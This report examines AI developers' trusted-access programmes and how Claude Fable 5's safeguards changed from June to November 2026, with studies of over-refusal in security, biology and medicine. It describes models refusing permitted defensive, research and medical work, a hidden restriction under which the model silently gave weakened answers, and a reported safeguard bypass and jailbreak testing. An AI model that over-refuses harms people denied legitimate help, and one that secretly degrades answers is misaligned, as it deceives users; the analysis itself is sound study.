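OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* began with select institutions that already had contracts with the company. It gave their researchers more detailed answers to dual-use questions but still blocked help with weapons. OpenAI conceded that its standard safeguards could "create high friction for some researchers". Its newer programme, described in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, is open to applications from organisations. Approved organisations may use OpenAI's mainline models for the purposes approved in their application, such as developing vaccines and analysing genomes. GPT-Rosalind,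 a more capable model for frontier life-science research, requires a separate application.

An applicant must have a way for staff to report misconduct, controls against insiders abusing their access, and a named person in charge of monitoring that access. It must also tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects unauthorised use. A university or drug company can probably meet these terms, but a biologist working alone cannot join the programme. The cost rule supports stricter checks in biology than in cybersecurity, because a mistake in biology could do much more harm, but it supports excluding people for lacking an employer only if employers' controls reduce the risk.

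### Who is left out

Independent security researchers have gained the most from the recent changes. Moussouris objected in July that most organisations that need help would never qualify for Mythos. Since October, Anthropic has let even individuals apply for it, which weakens her objection. But neither company normally gives individuals the tier that covers writing exploits, and some bug hunters need a working exploit to convince a software company that a flaw is serious.

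Paperwork is often the obstacle for small security firms. A firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof can still get Red Team Access from Anthropic if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers and can show recent work. It also needs background checks and devices it controls. Using the model on a client's systems requires separate approval. OpenAI does not allow client work under Daybreak and directs firms that do such work to a partner programme. A new consultancy with one employee would struggle to meet either company's terms.

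The developers mainly reply by bringing the benefits to people who don't have direct access. Anthropic is working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products. Customers cannot instruct the model in these products, as with Anthropic's own code scanner. Anthropic has also set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, and in *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission*, Anthropic (2026) offers open-source projects free regular scans. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services.

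Organizations with access can also share their findings with those without it. Quartz (2026) reported that large US banks passed findings from Mythos on to smaller banks. This works well when both use the same software, but it doesn't help with flaws in programs that only the smaller bank runs.

Foreign users face more uncertainty. When deciding on an application, Anthropic considers the local legal environment, the risk that someone will divert the model to other uses, and the risk that a government will compel access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or police, and reviews every application for the highest tier with the US government. These concerns are reasonable, but they can count against an honest defender because of where that person works.

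Both companies serve defenders abroad, contrary to the charge that access is only for Americans. The organisations that gained access to Mythos in June were based in 15 countries. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes work with NATO and allied governments. These arrangements offer little to a hospital in a country without close ties to the United States.

### Stolen accounts and insiders

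Trusted access creates accounts that are worth stealing. If each account has a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a year, a programme with 200 accounts has about an 18% chance of losing at least one that year. A programme with 10,000 accounts would lose about ten on average. Wider access therefore requires better account security to keep the total risk the same.

An unauthorised group reportedly gained access to a restricted Anthropic model within days of its launch, according to a headline from the news site VKTR.

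OpenAI now requires individual Daybreak users to sign in with a hardware security key, a small physical device, so a stolen password alone is not enough to get in. Anthropic will require similar protection for Defense Access from 15 December 2026 and will stop accepting the long-lived digital keys that programs use to connect. Some activities stay blocked in every tier, so even a thief who got in would not have a completely unrestricted model.

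None of these measures stops an employee with legitimate access from abusing it. Background checks and limits on the number of users help a little. Monitoring probably helps more, so Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain their data. This is a drawback for a security firm whose conversations with the model may describe unfixed flaws in its clients' systems. Organisations with an existing exemption don't have to meet this requirement, and Anthropic plans to let others store the data in cloud systems that they control.

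OpenAI's biology terms also make the customer pay third-party claims that arise when someone uses the customer's access credentials in violation of the terms. This gives laboratories a strong reason to guard their accounts, but it may deter small laboratories, which could be liable for as much as large ones.

### Developers as gatekeepers

Anthropic and OpenAI decide which defenders get the best tools, and Axios has called them "cybersecurity's kingmakers". OpenAI lets companies such as CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks build its cyber models into their products, which could give those companies an advantage over rivals OpenAI has not approved. Anthropic sells its own code-scanning service, so some applicants to its programme may also compete with it.

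OpenAI argues in its cybersecurity action plan that advanced capabilities will not stay with a few American companies for long, and that trusted defenders should have wide access to them in the meantime. If that is right, those companies' control over who gets the capabilities is temporary. But even a few months' head start can matter to a firm that sells security, and the same companies will control access to the next model.

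Anthropic publishes its tiers, the evidence it wants and the main reasons it might reject an organisation. This makes arbitrary decisions easier to spot, although the company can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. The US government also has a part in top-tier decisions, but it has its own interests, and a foreign applicant may trust it less than the company. An independent appeals body would answer the objection better. At present, a rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic also decides the new application.

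## The safeguards of Claude Fable 5, June to November 2026

Anthropic tightened or loosened the safeguards on its Fable models five times in the five months after their launch, and publicly described most of the changes. A model may start blocking less because its classifier has become more accurate or because its developer has decided to allow more. The Fable announcements give some evidence about which happened each time.

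### The launch on 9 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards lifted, to a small group of security partners. Anthropic had kept its first model of this class from the public since April because its safeguards were not strong enough. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of people working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

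Fable 5's cyber classifiers covered the whole course of an attack, including scouting a network and moving from one machine to the next. In biology, Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about weapons. It said it blocked much more with Fable 5 because it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research, and because its models had become better at practical scientific work. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

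Early tests of the safeguards went well. An outside bounty programme produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. In another test, Fable 5 complied with none of an outside partner's harmful cyber requests, even when the partner added any of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. But Anthropic disclosed that UK AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing.

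Anthropic's early data showed fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions, but several security specialists reported that the safeguards interfered with routine work. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force, as saying that the model rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, a security veteran, found that asking the model to write secure code triggered the safeguards. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that the system had rerouted routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics.

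These reports show what kind of work the classifiers were blocking, but not how often it happened. Anthropic's list of intended blocks, published in July, classed secure coding and incident response as benign. By that standard, Suiche and Lee had run into false positives. They had less guidance in June. The launch announcement said that the classifiers covered exploitation and other offensive tasks, and warned that some harmless requests would trigger them, but it did not list the defensive work that Anthropic meant to allow.

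The block on biologists' requests was mostly deliberate. Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, knowing that this would frustrate people with legitimate questions. The rerouting could affect a student revising for an exam as well as a researcher altering a virus.

Evaluators could not always tell whether Fable 5 had failed a task or a classifier had stopped it from trying, especially in long tests where the system switched models partway through.

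The commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* defends the launch settings by arguing that users were never going to get an unrestricted Mythos 5. Without Fable 5, they would have used Opus for everything, so falling back to Opus 5% of the time was still an improvement. This is a good argument for releasing the model with imperfect safeguards, but a weaker one for making them so broad, because a more accurate classifier would have given users more of Fable 5 for the same protection. The argument also applies less to a security specialist whose work triggered a fallback most of the time.

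### Hidden limits on help with building AI

One restriction at launch, unlike the others, allowed Fable 5 to give a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. It applied to requests for certain kinds of help with developing advanced AI. Anthropic had publicly announced the policy, but users could not tell when it applied to them.

Anthropic linked the restriction to concerns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. On a personal blog, Willison (2026) called this justification "pretty science-fiction" and objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" about designing chips for machine learning. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, calls the limits on Fable 5 unprecedented.

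A weakened answer can do more damage than a refusal because the user may act on it. An engineer who gets a refusal can ask another model or read a textbook, but one who gets a subtly poor design may spend days building it.

On 11 June, two days after the launch, Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible. Its revised system card describes a safeguard that passes the request to an Opus model, as the cyber and biology safeguards do. Anthropic warned that the visible version would catch more harmless requests.

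Showing users a notice when a restriction applies can increase false positives. People who want to get around the restriction can reword a request until the notice stops appearing, so the classifier has to catch a wider range of wordings, including some that harmless users would choose. A hidden restriction can be narrower because people cannot easily tell which wording got past it.

The hidden version might therefore have affected fewer people, but they could not notice an error or complain about it. Anthropic's estimate that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic was also very hard for outsiders to check. Visible fallbacks let users count how often the safeguard interrupts them. The stronger model still withheld help with AI development after the change, so the change was not a decision to allow more of it.

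### The export controls of 12 June

The next day, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order took effect immediately and required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

According to Anthropic, the order came after the government learned that the Amazon researchers had reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic and the government appear to have disagreed about how serious the bypass was.

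Anthropic called the bypass minor because it had unlocked only routine defensive work and because weaker models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws.

The government's order implies a graver view, which there are reasons to take seriously. Anthropic had described these as the strongest safeguards it had applied to any model, yet the government knew of a way past them within three days of the launch. The comparison with weaker models is also incomplete. According to Moussouris, the researchers used code with known flaws and code in which they had planted flaws. If those flaws were easy to find, weaker models would find them too, and the result would not show whether the same technique could make Fable 5 reveal flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find.

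The comparison is good evidence that the material in the report was of little use to attackers, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could have unlocked. To find out, testers would have to try the technique on software with much harder flaws.

Anthropic says that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". It is less clear what the decision to lift the controls on 30 June implies about the original safeguards, because Anthropic had trained a new classifier by then. Officials may have concluded that the bypass was never a serious problem, or that Anthropic had fixed it.

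*100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reported on 15 June that roughly 100 security leaders wanted the government to reverse the order. They argued, as Moussouris did, that it took a tool away from defenders, while GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, took Fable 5's place. If attackers could do the same work with another model, even a serious bypass of Fable 5's safeguards might not justify a ban.

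### The return on 1 July

Fable 5 came back after 19 days with a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said the model might still provide some information in the remaining cases, but too little to help an attacker. The new classifier also interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often, though Anthropic did not publish how much more.

On this evidence, the classifier had become stricter, but there is no sign that it had become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. By Anthropic's reading, the technique it now blocked had worked only on requests in the safety margin, which were unlikely to be harmful. The company was therefore interrupting a larger number of legitimate programmers to stop something it regarded as routine defensive work. The change makes more sense as a way to resolve the dispute with the government than as a response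 to the danger Anthropic described.

Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to future models and their safeguards. That could help prevent another sudden suspension, because officials would know more about a safeguard before someone reported a way around it.

Some users thought the model had become less capable during its absence. According to paddo, an outside benchmarking firm took a day to find that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8 and that the model itself had not changed. paddo says this happened quietly, although Anthropic had said it would notify users whenever a request went to Opus. A notice may not help much if the person reading the final result did not watch the task run.

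### The biology update of 7 August

Anthropic next loosened the biology safeguards. In its own tests across its products, fallbacks on biology requests fell by about 85%. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology.

Anthropic had two reasons for keeping those restrictions. Its tests suggested that Fable 5 could give someone making a biological weapon significant help that they could not find elsewhere. It also cited a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states probably have active programmes to develop biological and chemical weapons.

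The update changed both the policy and the classifier. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to allow ordinary health questions, so even a classifier no better than the old one would have blocked much less.

But the new rules also required the classifier to make finer distinctions. Recognising the subject had been enough to block nearly all biology, but now the classifier had to distinguish a patient's question about a viral infection from a virologist's question about how the virus enters a cell. Anthropic says the retrained classifier is better at this.

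The 85% figure cannot show how much better. Suppose there were 1,000 biology fallbacks before the update, and 100 of them involved work that Anthropic still wanted to block. An 85% reduction leaves 150 fallbacks, which could include very different mixtures of correct and mistaken blocks:

| After the update | Accurate classifier | Less accurate classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Requests correctly blocked | 100 | 60 |
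| Harmless requests blocked | 50 | 90 |
| Requests wrongly allowed | 0 | 40 |
| Total fallbacks | 150 | 150 |

The less accurate classifier would let through 40 requests that Anthropic meant to stop, and the company could still truthfully report an 85% reduction.

The looser policy allowed medical questions, so attackers may also have had a better chance of getting dangerous work through by disguising it as one. This disguise gained them little when the system blocked almost all biology. A retrained classifier might recognise it, but this has to be tested.

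Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful requests and dual-use research, but its announcement gives no miss rate or results from attempts to get around it. There is therefore little public evidence that the new classifier is as robust as the old one, in the area where Anthropic thinks misuse could be catastrophic.

### Fable 5.1 on 1 September

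Anthropic similarly loosened the cybersecurity safeguards in Fable 5.1. Kelly, in *Claude Fable 5.1*, reports Anthropic's figure of about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Kelly writes for Waxell, which has a product to promote, and argues that businesses now have to do the screening that Anthropic has given up. If most of the lost interventions were false alarms, businesses have little to replace.

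Part of the reduction came from a policy change that allowed Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, as Opus 5 already could. Its classifiers still block searches for flaws in compiled programs. At the same time, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the new model was more capable.

Anthropic's tests of the model without safeguards help explain why it loosened one restriction while widening the margin:

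| Test | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source trials in which the model found at least a crash | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| Full exploits in 250 attempts on Firefox | 131 | 221 | 245 |

Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1, was no better than Opus 5 at finding flaws in open-source software. Anyone could already use Opus 5 for that, so allowing Fable 5.1 to find flaws probably gave attackers little extra help. But the model was much better than Opus 5 at turning flaws into exploits, so a request for an exploit that got past the classifiers could do more damage.

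The 60% figure combines this change of policy with any improvement in the classifier. Let v be the share of Fable 5's interventions that involved searches Anthropic now allows, and suppose that all of those searches now get through. Then:

required drop in all other interventions = 1 − 0.4 / (1 − v)

| Share of old interventions that the new policy allows | Drop needed in the rest |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
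| 20% | 50% |
| 40% | 33% |
| 60% | 0% |

Anthropic has not published what share of the old interventions were searches of source code. If it was 60%, the new policy could explain the whole reduction, but if it was only 20%, the other interventions would also have had to fall by half to produce the same reduction.

A separate test gives better evidence of fewer errors. Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older Opus models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions, which covered work such as writing secure code and responding to attacks. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did. Anthropic had already intended to allow such work under its published policy.

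Anthropic acknowledges that even this improvement may be partly due to the change of policy. Programmers often have to search for a flaw before they can fix it, so a classifier trained to block such searches will probably block some repairs too. Once searches are allowed, those repairs are less similar to anything the classifier has to block. Users still benefit, but the classifier may not have become much better at recognising attacks.

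Anthropic also tested whether the looser safeguards still stopped harmful requests. The new classifiers flagged every example in Anthropic's set of harmful cyber requests. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 against an automated attacker, and private testers found no universal jailbreak. This is much stronger evidence than Anthropic published for the biology update, because Anthropic measured both how often the safeguards missed harmful requests and how often they blocked harmless ones, and it used an attacker that could adapt.

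The way Anthropic built the classifiers may have helped. They use a two-stage cascade modelled on its Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic trained them on harmful exchanges, on versions altered to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most, and on new attacks from automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long tasks because it thinks they make widespread abuse possible. Training on such attacks should let a classifier stop them with a smaller margin, although Anthropic does not report how much each step contributed.

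The biology safeguards stayed the same in this release. Fable 5.1 was more likely than Opus 5 to interrupt harmless cyber work, even after the reduction.

### Fable 5.2 in November

On 9 November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2. Pogorelec reports that it blocked 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before. The model still blocks penetration testing and exploit writing, so a large change in the cyber policy is less likely to explain the drop than it was in September.

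The classifier may have improved, but Anthropic could also have narrowed the safety margin. A narrower margin would reduce the number of blocks even if the classifier were no more accurate and the company's view of what is harmful had not changed. It might also make the system easier to attack. Showing that the safeguards are equally strong therefore requires test results for both versions against the same attackers.

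The reduction for Fable 5.1 is in cyber interventions per session in Claude Code, while the reduction for Fable 5.2 is in blocked requests in early tests. Because these measures differ, multiplying the remaining shares (0.40 × 0.45) to conclude that 18% of the original blocks remain could be badly misleading.

Wider access to Mythos also complicates comparisons of real traffic. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs organisations doing security or biomedical work to the company's recently expanded verification programmes. Those that qualify can move to Mythos, and their blocked requests then no longer count towards Fable's block rate. That rate would fall even if Fable's classifiers treated every request as before.

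### Missing figures and the limits of one case

Outsiders can test Fable by sending it harmless questions and counting the fallbacks, or by trying to get harmful requests past the classifiers. But only Anthropic can see how fallbacks in real traffic divide between biology, cybersecurity and other subjects. It also has the best information on how many real attempts at misuse its classifiers have stopped. The figures for the reductions (85%, 60% and 55%) all come from Anthropic, which wants customers to find its models useful and governments to consider them safe.

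Anthropic could test every version of the classifiers under the same policy, with the same requests and attackers, to show which changes made them more accurate.

The cyber results from September are still useful evidence that a developer can block far less legitimate work without a measured loss of robustness. But Fable 5 was a favourable case, because Anthropic had deliberately made its launch safeguards stricter than it wanted and so had many harmless blocks to remove. If a developer starts with a narrow policy and an accurate classifier, a further 60% reduction may let much more misuse through.

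The case also does not show whether Anthropic was right to launch with strict safeguards and loosen them later. Users got a more capable model weeks or months earlier than they otherwise would have, but many specialists could not use it for their work. Judging that choice requires estimating what the blocked work was worth and how much misuse the safeguards prevented.

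## Harm from blocking legitimate use

Wrongly blocking a request does harm when the user needed the answer and could not easily get one as good elsewhere. Refusal rates do not measure this harm because they leave out what the user did next. Experiments and careful comparisons of real traffic come closest to measuring it. Surveys mostly record how people felt, and testimony can show that a kind of harm occurs but not how often.

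### What users do after a refusal

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse one user and answer another who sent the same message. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) used this randomness to estimate the effect of a refusal from records of real conversations. In one case, two users asked in identical words for a violent, gangster-style speech. The user the model refused left, while the user it answered kept chatting.

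Kireyev obtained 13 reasonably precise estimates of how a refusal affects whether users send another message, covering different models and groups of users. In seven of them, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send one, and the other six showed no clear effect. Comparing refused users with everyone else would have exaggerated the loss, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave early anyway. For one model, Koala, that comparison gave a drop of 21 points, which shrank to 3 after Kireyev corrected for this tendency.

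These data are good evidence that refusals drive some people away, but weaker evidence of harm. They come from older models and cover only prompts that a moderation tool rated as at least slightly risky, so some of the refusals were right. The data don't distinguish a thief who gives up from a novelist who does. They also end with the user's next message, so they don't show whether someone who left found the answer elsewhere in a minute or abandoned a week's work.

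In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), an experiment with about 600 people, participants judged refusals less harshly when the system explained them. How often the system refused made no significant difference overall. Participants gave these opinions after a session, so the result concerns annoyance rather than lost work.

### Cyber defence

Safety training may affect the quality of a model's defensive security work as well as how often it refuses. *Beyond Refusal* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that 9.0% of an open model's security patches compiled, compared with 32.8% for a version without its refusal training. A patch that compiles may still fail to fix the flaw, however, and the original model did better at some simpler tasks, such as recognising vulnerable code.

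*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests. They refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack, 34.3% of those about analysing malware, and none about analysing logs.

Saying that the work was authorised did not reduce refusals. The models refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned permission or the competition, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed those statements, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Attackers often claim to be authorised too, so the models may have learned to treat such claims as a warning sign.

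These refusal rates are probably too high. Campbell and colleagues counted refusals by searching for set phrases. This method flagged 50% of a sample, but human reviewers found refusals in only 35% of it. They also treated every request from the competition as legitimate, including one student's request for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, which a model could reasonably hesitate over. The researchers planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its score, which would have come close to measuring the harm from refusals, but they report no result.

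The clearest case of safeguards blocking defensive work comes from July 2026, when an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its team tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The team ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers instead.

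Hugging Face says AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. A team without a substitute might have lost most of that time saving. Hugging Face lost only the time it took to switch, and doesn't say how long that was. It adds that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, as saying that the safeguards "actually impaired defensive security". Sacks saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones perform. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that defenders need open models that work "without asking anyone's permission". Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but its account of the blocked requests is specific and plausible.

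### The argument that refusals favour attackers

Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the technology company Cisco, calls the cost of such refusals a "safety penalty". Its argument has four steps:

1. Most security teams rely on hosted models and cannot change their safeguards.
2. Each refusal sends an analyst back to manual work, which costs time during an attack.
3. Attackers can choose open models with few restrictions, so they do not pay this cost.
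4. Open models have closed most of the gap in ability, so defenders no longer get much in return for accepting the restrictions.

Talos concludes that security teams should control their own safeguards, for example by running a model themselves or by sending refused requests to a less restricted one.

The argument is strongest for malware analysis and live incidents, where the material inevitably looks like an attack. But defenders can download the same open models as attackers, which weakens the conclusion that attackers have a lasting advantage. Defenders' disadvantage is that they have to prepare a model in advance. In an article for SANS, Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the Hugging Face attack, advises teams to test an open-weight model before they need it. He warns that a procedure for requesting an exception is no substitute for a model that already works.

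Talos gives no data on how often models refuse defenders' requests or how much time defenders lose as a result. It says that changing models delayed Hugging Face's response, a claim that does not appear in Hugging Face's own account. Cisco also has a commercial interest in the advice, since it sells security products and equipment that companies can use to run their own models.

A broader survey suggests that most security teams have bigger problems with AI than refusals. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026) describes a SANS survey of 536 IT and security professionals, 63% of whom reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats. The main failures were false alarms, undetected new threats and confident wrong answers. Refusals may be a bigger problem for specialists who reverse-engineer malware.

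### Research in biology

Biologists face higher refusal rates than the students in the security competition did. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 tasks with a hidden danger. One routine task was to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as in antivenom research. A dangerous one asked for help producing an unnamed protein, and only the attached sequence file showed that it was a toxin.

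The systems refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the dangerous ones, depending on the model and the software around it. Nearly every system refused the routine tasks more often than the dangerous ones, so on these tasks the safeguards hindered researchers while missing many of the dangers. The providers' filters caused most refusals, apparently by reacting to words such as "pathogen" rather than to the biology in the files.

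Wintermute and colleagues do not consider every refusal of a routine task an error, since some of the work is dual-use. They also wrote the dangerous tasks to avoid obvious warning words, so the comparison does not show how the filters treat openly dangerous requests. Still, a refusal can stop an agent's entire task. If refusals were independent, even the lowest refusal rate, 7%, would interrupt about half the projects with ten such tasks.

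Researchers who are refused by one company's model can often get an answer from another's. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent the same 141 protein-design prompts to 19 models and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. Some prompts involved harmless human proteins and others involved proteins from dangerous organisms, so a lower refusal rate is not always better. Weidener and colleagues work for a company that applies AI to science and would benefit from fewer refusals, but they published most of their prompts, which lets others check the result.

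Stricter models did not always provide more protection. The gap between Claude Opus 4.7's refusal rates for dual-use and harmless prompts was 65% smaller than for earlier versions. The model was no better at detecting dual-use work, so the extra refusals blocked harmless research. Neither study measured how many experiments researchers delayed or abandoned.

### Medicine and health questions

Fable 5's early biology safeguards also blocked medical questions. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, tested the model through the interface that software developers use, before Anthropic loosened those safeguards in August. These are the results on three written tests:

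| Test | Fable 5 refused | Fable 5 correct, refusals counted as wrong | Fable 5 correct when it answered | Opus 4.8 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, medical licensing questions | 17.4% | 79.7% | 96.6% | 95.0% |
| PubMedQA, questions about research papers | 20.0% | 65.0% | 81.3% | 75.2% |
| MedXpertQA, specialist exam questions | 12.4% | 57.7% | 66.1% | 52.7% |

On the licensing questions, refusals moved the best of the four models tested to last place. The result was even more extreme on a test of rare diseases, in which each question lists a patient's symptoms and asks for ten possible diagnoses. Fable 5 refused 99.4% of the cases. Many described children with inherited metabolic disorders, which have no obvious connection to weapons. Opus 4.8 refused none and listed the right diagnosis 56.8% of the time.

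Anthropic had said that Opus 4.8 would handle blocked requests, but Okonkwo and colleagues saw no sign of this in testing. All 1,945 refusals listed Fable 5 as the responding model, and most contained no text. Software that relied on an automatic fallback would have shown the doctor nothing. The study shows how much a block can reduce a medical tool's usefulness, but it used test cases and did not measure effects on patients.

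The fallback did operate on Anthropic's own website. During Fable 5's first four days, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues entered 500 health questions there, of the kind people type into search engines (*Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, 2026). The system sent 48.6% of them to Opus 4.8, including 32 of 36 about cancer and 23 of 29 about reproduction or pregnancy. It rerouted "Can low blood pressure cause blue lips?" but let Fable 5 answer the same question about high blood pressure.

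The 48.6% figure probably overstates how much these users lost. The researchers did not record Opus 4.8's answers, so they could not tell whether anyone would have gone without help. More worryingly, Fable 5 stopped partway through answering another 21 questions. A patient who reads only the first half of an answer may miss a warning at the end.

### Distress, sexual health and unequal treatment

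A refusal can hurt someone who came for comfort, even if the withheld information is easy to find elsewhere. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used AI for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. One user remarked on how alcohol affects people as they age, and the chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice. Other users described feeling ashamed, angry and abandoned.

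The survey results were less one-sided than the interviews. On a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), users rated examples of refusals 3.64 on average and professionals rated them 4.07, close to the neutral point of 4. The examples came from news reports and online discussions, which mostly describe bad experiences. Both groups also expected the long-term effects to be better than the immediate ones. One man was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help but later decided it had been right. The study can explain how refusals hurt people, but it had too few participants to show how common such harm is.

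*Comparative evaluation of AI language models in educating patients* found that chatbots answered questions about women's sexual health about as accurately as an established patient-education website. This suggests that many users can get useful answers to ordinary questions, but it does not show how often chatbots refuse more explicit ones.

Some groups may face more refusals than others. In *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models*, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, refused 3 of 21 medical prompts that mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity and none of 17 that did not. Three refusals spread at random over the 38 prompts would all fall in the first group about 16% of the time, so this is only weak evidence of unequal treatment. The evidence about differences between languages is even weaker. Kireyev's traffic data, for example, cover only conversations that began in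 English.

### Where blocked users go

Critics of strict safeguards often predict that users will switch to less restricted models. Hugging Face did, but it is one company with unusual expertise in open models. In a more ordinary case, Claude Sonnet 5 suddenly refused to run a daily news digest for Mike Loukides, who writes about technology trends for the publisher O'Reilly, because the digest's instructions described one website as covering "vulnerabilities, exploits, threat reporting". A smaller Claude model ran the digest, and GPT-5.6 ran a very similar one. Loukides lost the original session, but he did not need an unrestricted model.

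These two cases show that some users switch, but they do not show how many. Traffic data from a single service cannot be used to estimate that number because they do not show where people go when they leave. An estimate would require following the same users across several services or surveying a representative sample of users.

The safety risk of switching models depends on which model the user switches to. Weidener and colleagues also tested 15 prompts that any careful model should refuse. All four Claude models refused every time, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 each refused only 1 of 75 attempts. A malicious user who switches to one of those two models meets much less resistance, although a biologist who switches for harmless work does not become dangerous. If users run an open model on their own computers, no outside company can review their accounts for signs of misuse.

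Attempts to get around refusals are better documented. In one group of GPT-3.5 Turbo conversations, Kireyev found that 78% of users' non-blank messages immediately after a refusal repeated or escalated the request. Jailbreak-style tactics appeared in 17.3% of these messages, compared with 4.6% after the model had complied. Kireyev traced much of this to a persistent set of users, some of whom may have been testing the model deliberately. The findings are therefore good evidence that refusals prompt some people to try again, but not that they lead ordinary users to attempt jailbreaks.

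Users may also stop reporting wrong blocks, which would deprive developers of examples for improving their classifiers. This is plausible, but developers cannot use their logs to count complaints that users never sent. Hugging Face did share its experience with the providers, and the message that stopped Loukides's digest invited feedback.

### When developers said they had been too strict

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that the company had made ChatGPT quite restrictive out of concern for users' mental health. He acknowledged that the restrictions had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people who had no mental health problems. His statement supports the users' complaints, although he did not say how many people the restrictions had affected. He was also announcing looser rules, which gave him a reason to emphasise the drawbacks of the old ones.

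Earlier models were often stricter than their developers intended. Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, became a standard example because it refused so many of XSTest's harmless questions. In February 2024, Google paused Gemini's ability to create pictures of people after it produced inaccurate historical images. Google admitted that the model had also become more cautious than intended and refused some harmless prompts.

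Leading models now rarely refuse such simple questions, and the strictest blocks more often come from deliberately broad classifiers. Adiniaev and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that it gave Fable 5 a wider safety margin than any earlier launch. Unlike Google, Anthropic had chosen to accept that some legitimate requests would be blocked. It later decided to loosen the safeguards, which shows that it wanted to block fewer of these requests, but not that it thought the original choice was wrong.

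### How much a blocked user loses

Defenders of strict safeguards reply that most requests pass, that a blocked user usually has another source, and that lost convenience is reversible. This is true of many users, and none of the studies above traces a patient's injury or a successful cyberattack to a refusal. But, as with fallbacks, the user's loss depends on how much better the blocked answer would have been than the substitute, and switching takes effort.

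The medical tests give a rough idea of the gap between the two answers. Suppose Fable 5 would have done as well on the questions it refused as on those it answered, and Opus 4.8 would have done as well on them as on the whole test. For every 1,000 refused questions, the number of correct answers lost would be:

| Test | With no substitute | With Opus 4.8 as the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 966 | 16 |
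| PubMedQA | 813 | 61 |
| MedXpertQA | 661 | 134 |

A substitute model removes almost all of the loss on licensing questions, but about a fifth remains on specialist questions, where Fable 5 has a larger lead. Substitution therefore removes the smallest share of the loss for the experts who have the most to gain from a stronger model.

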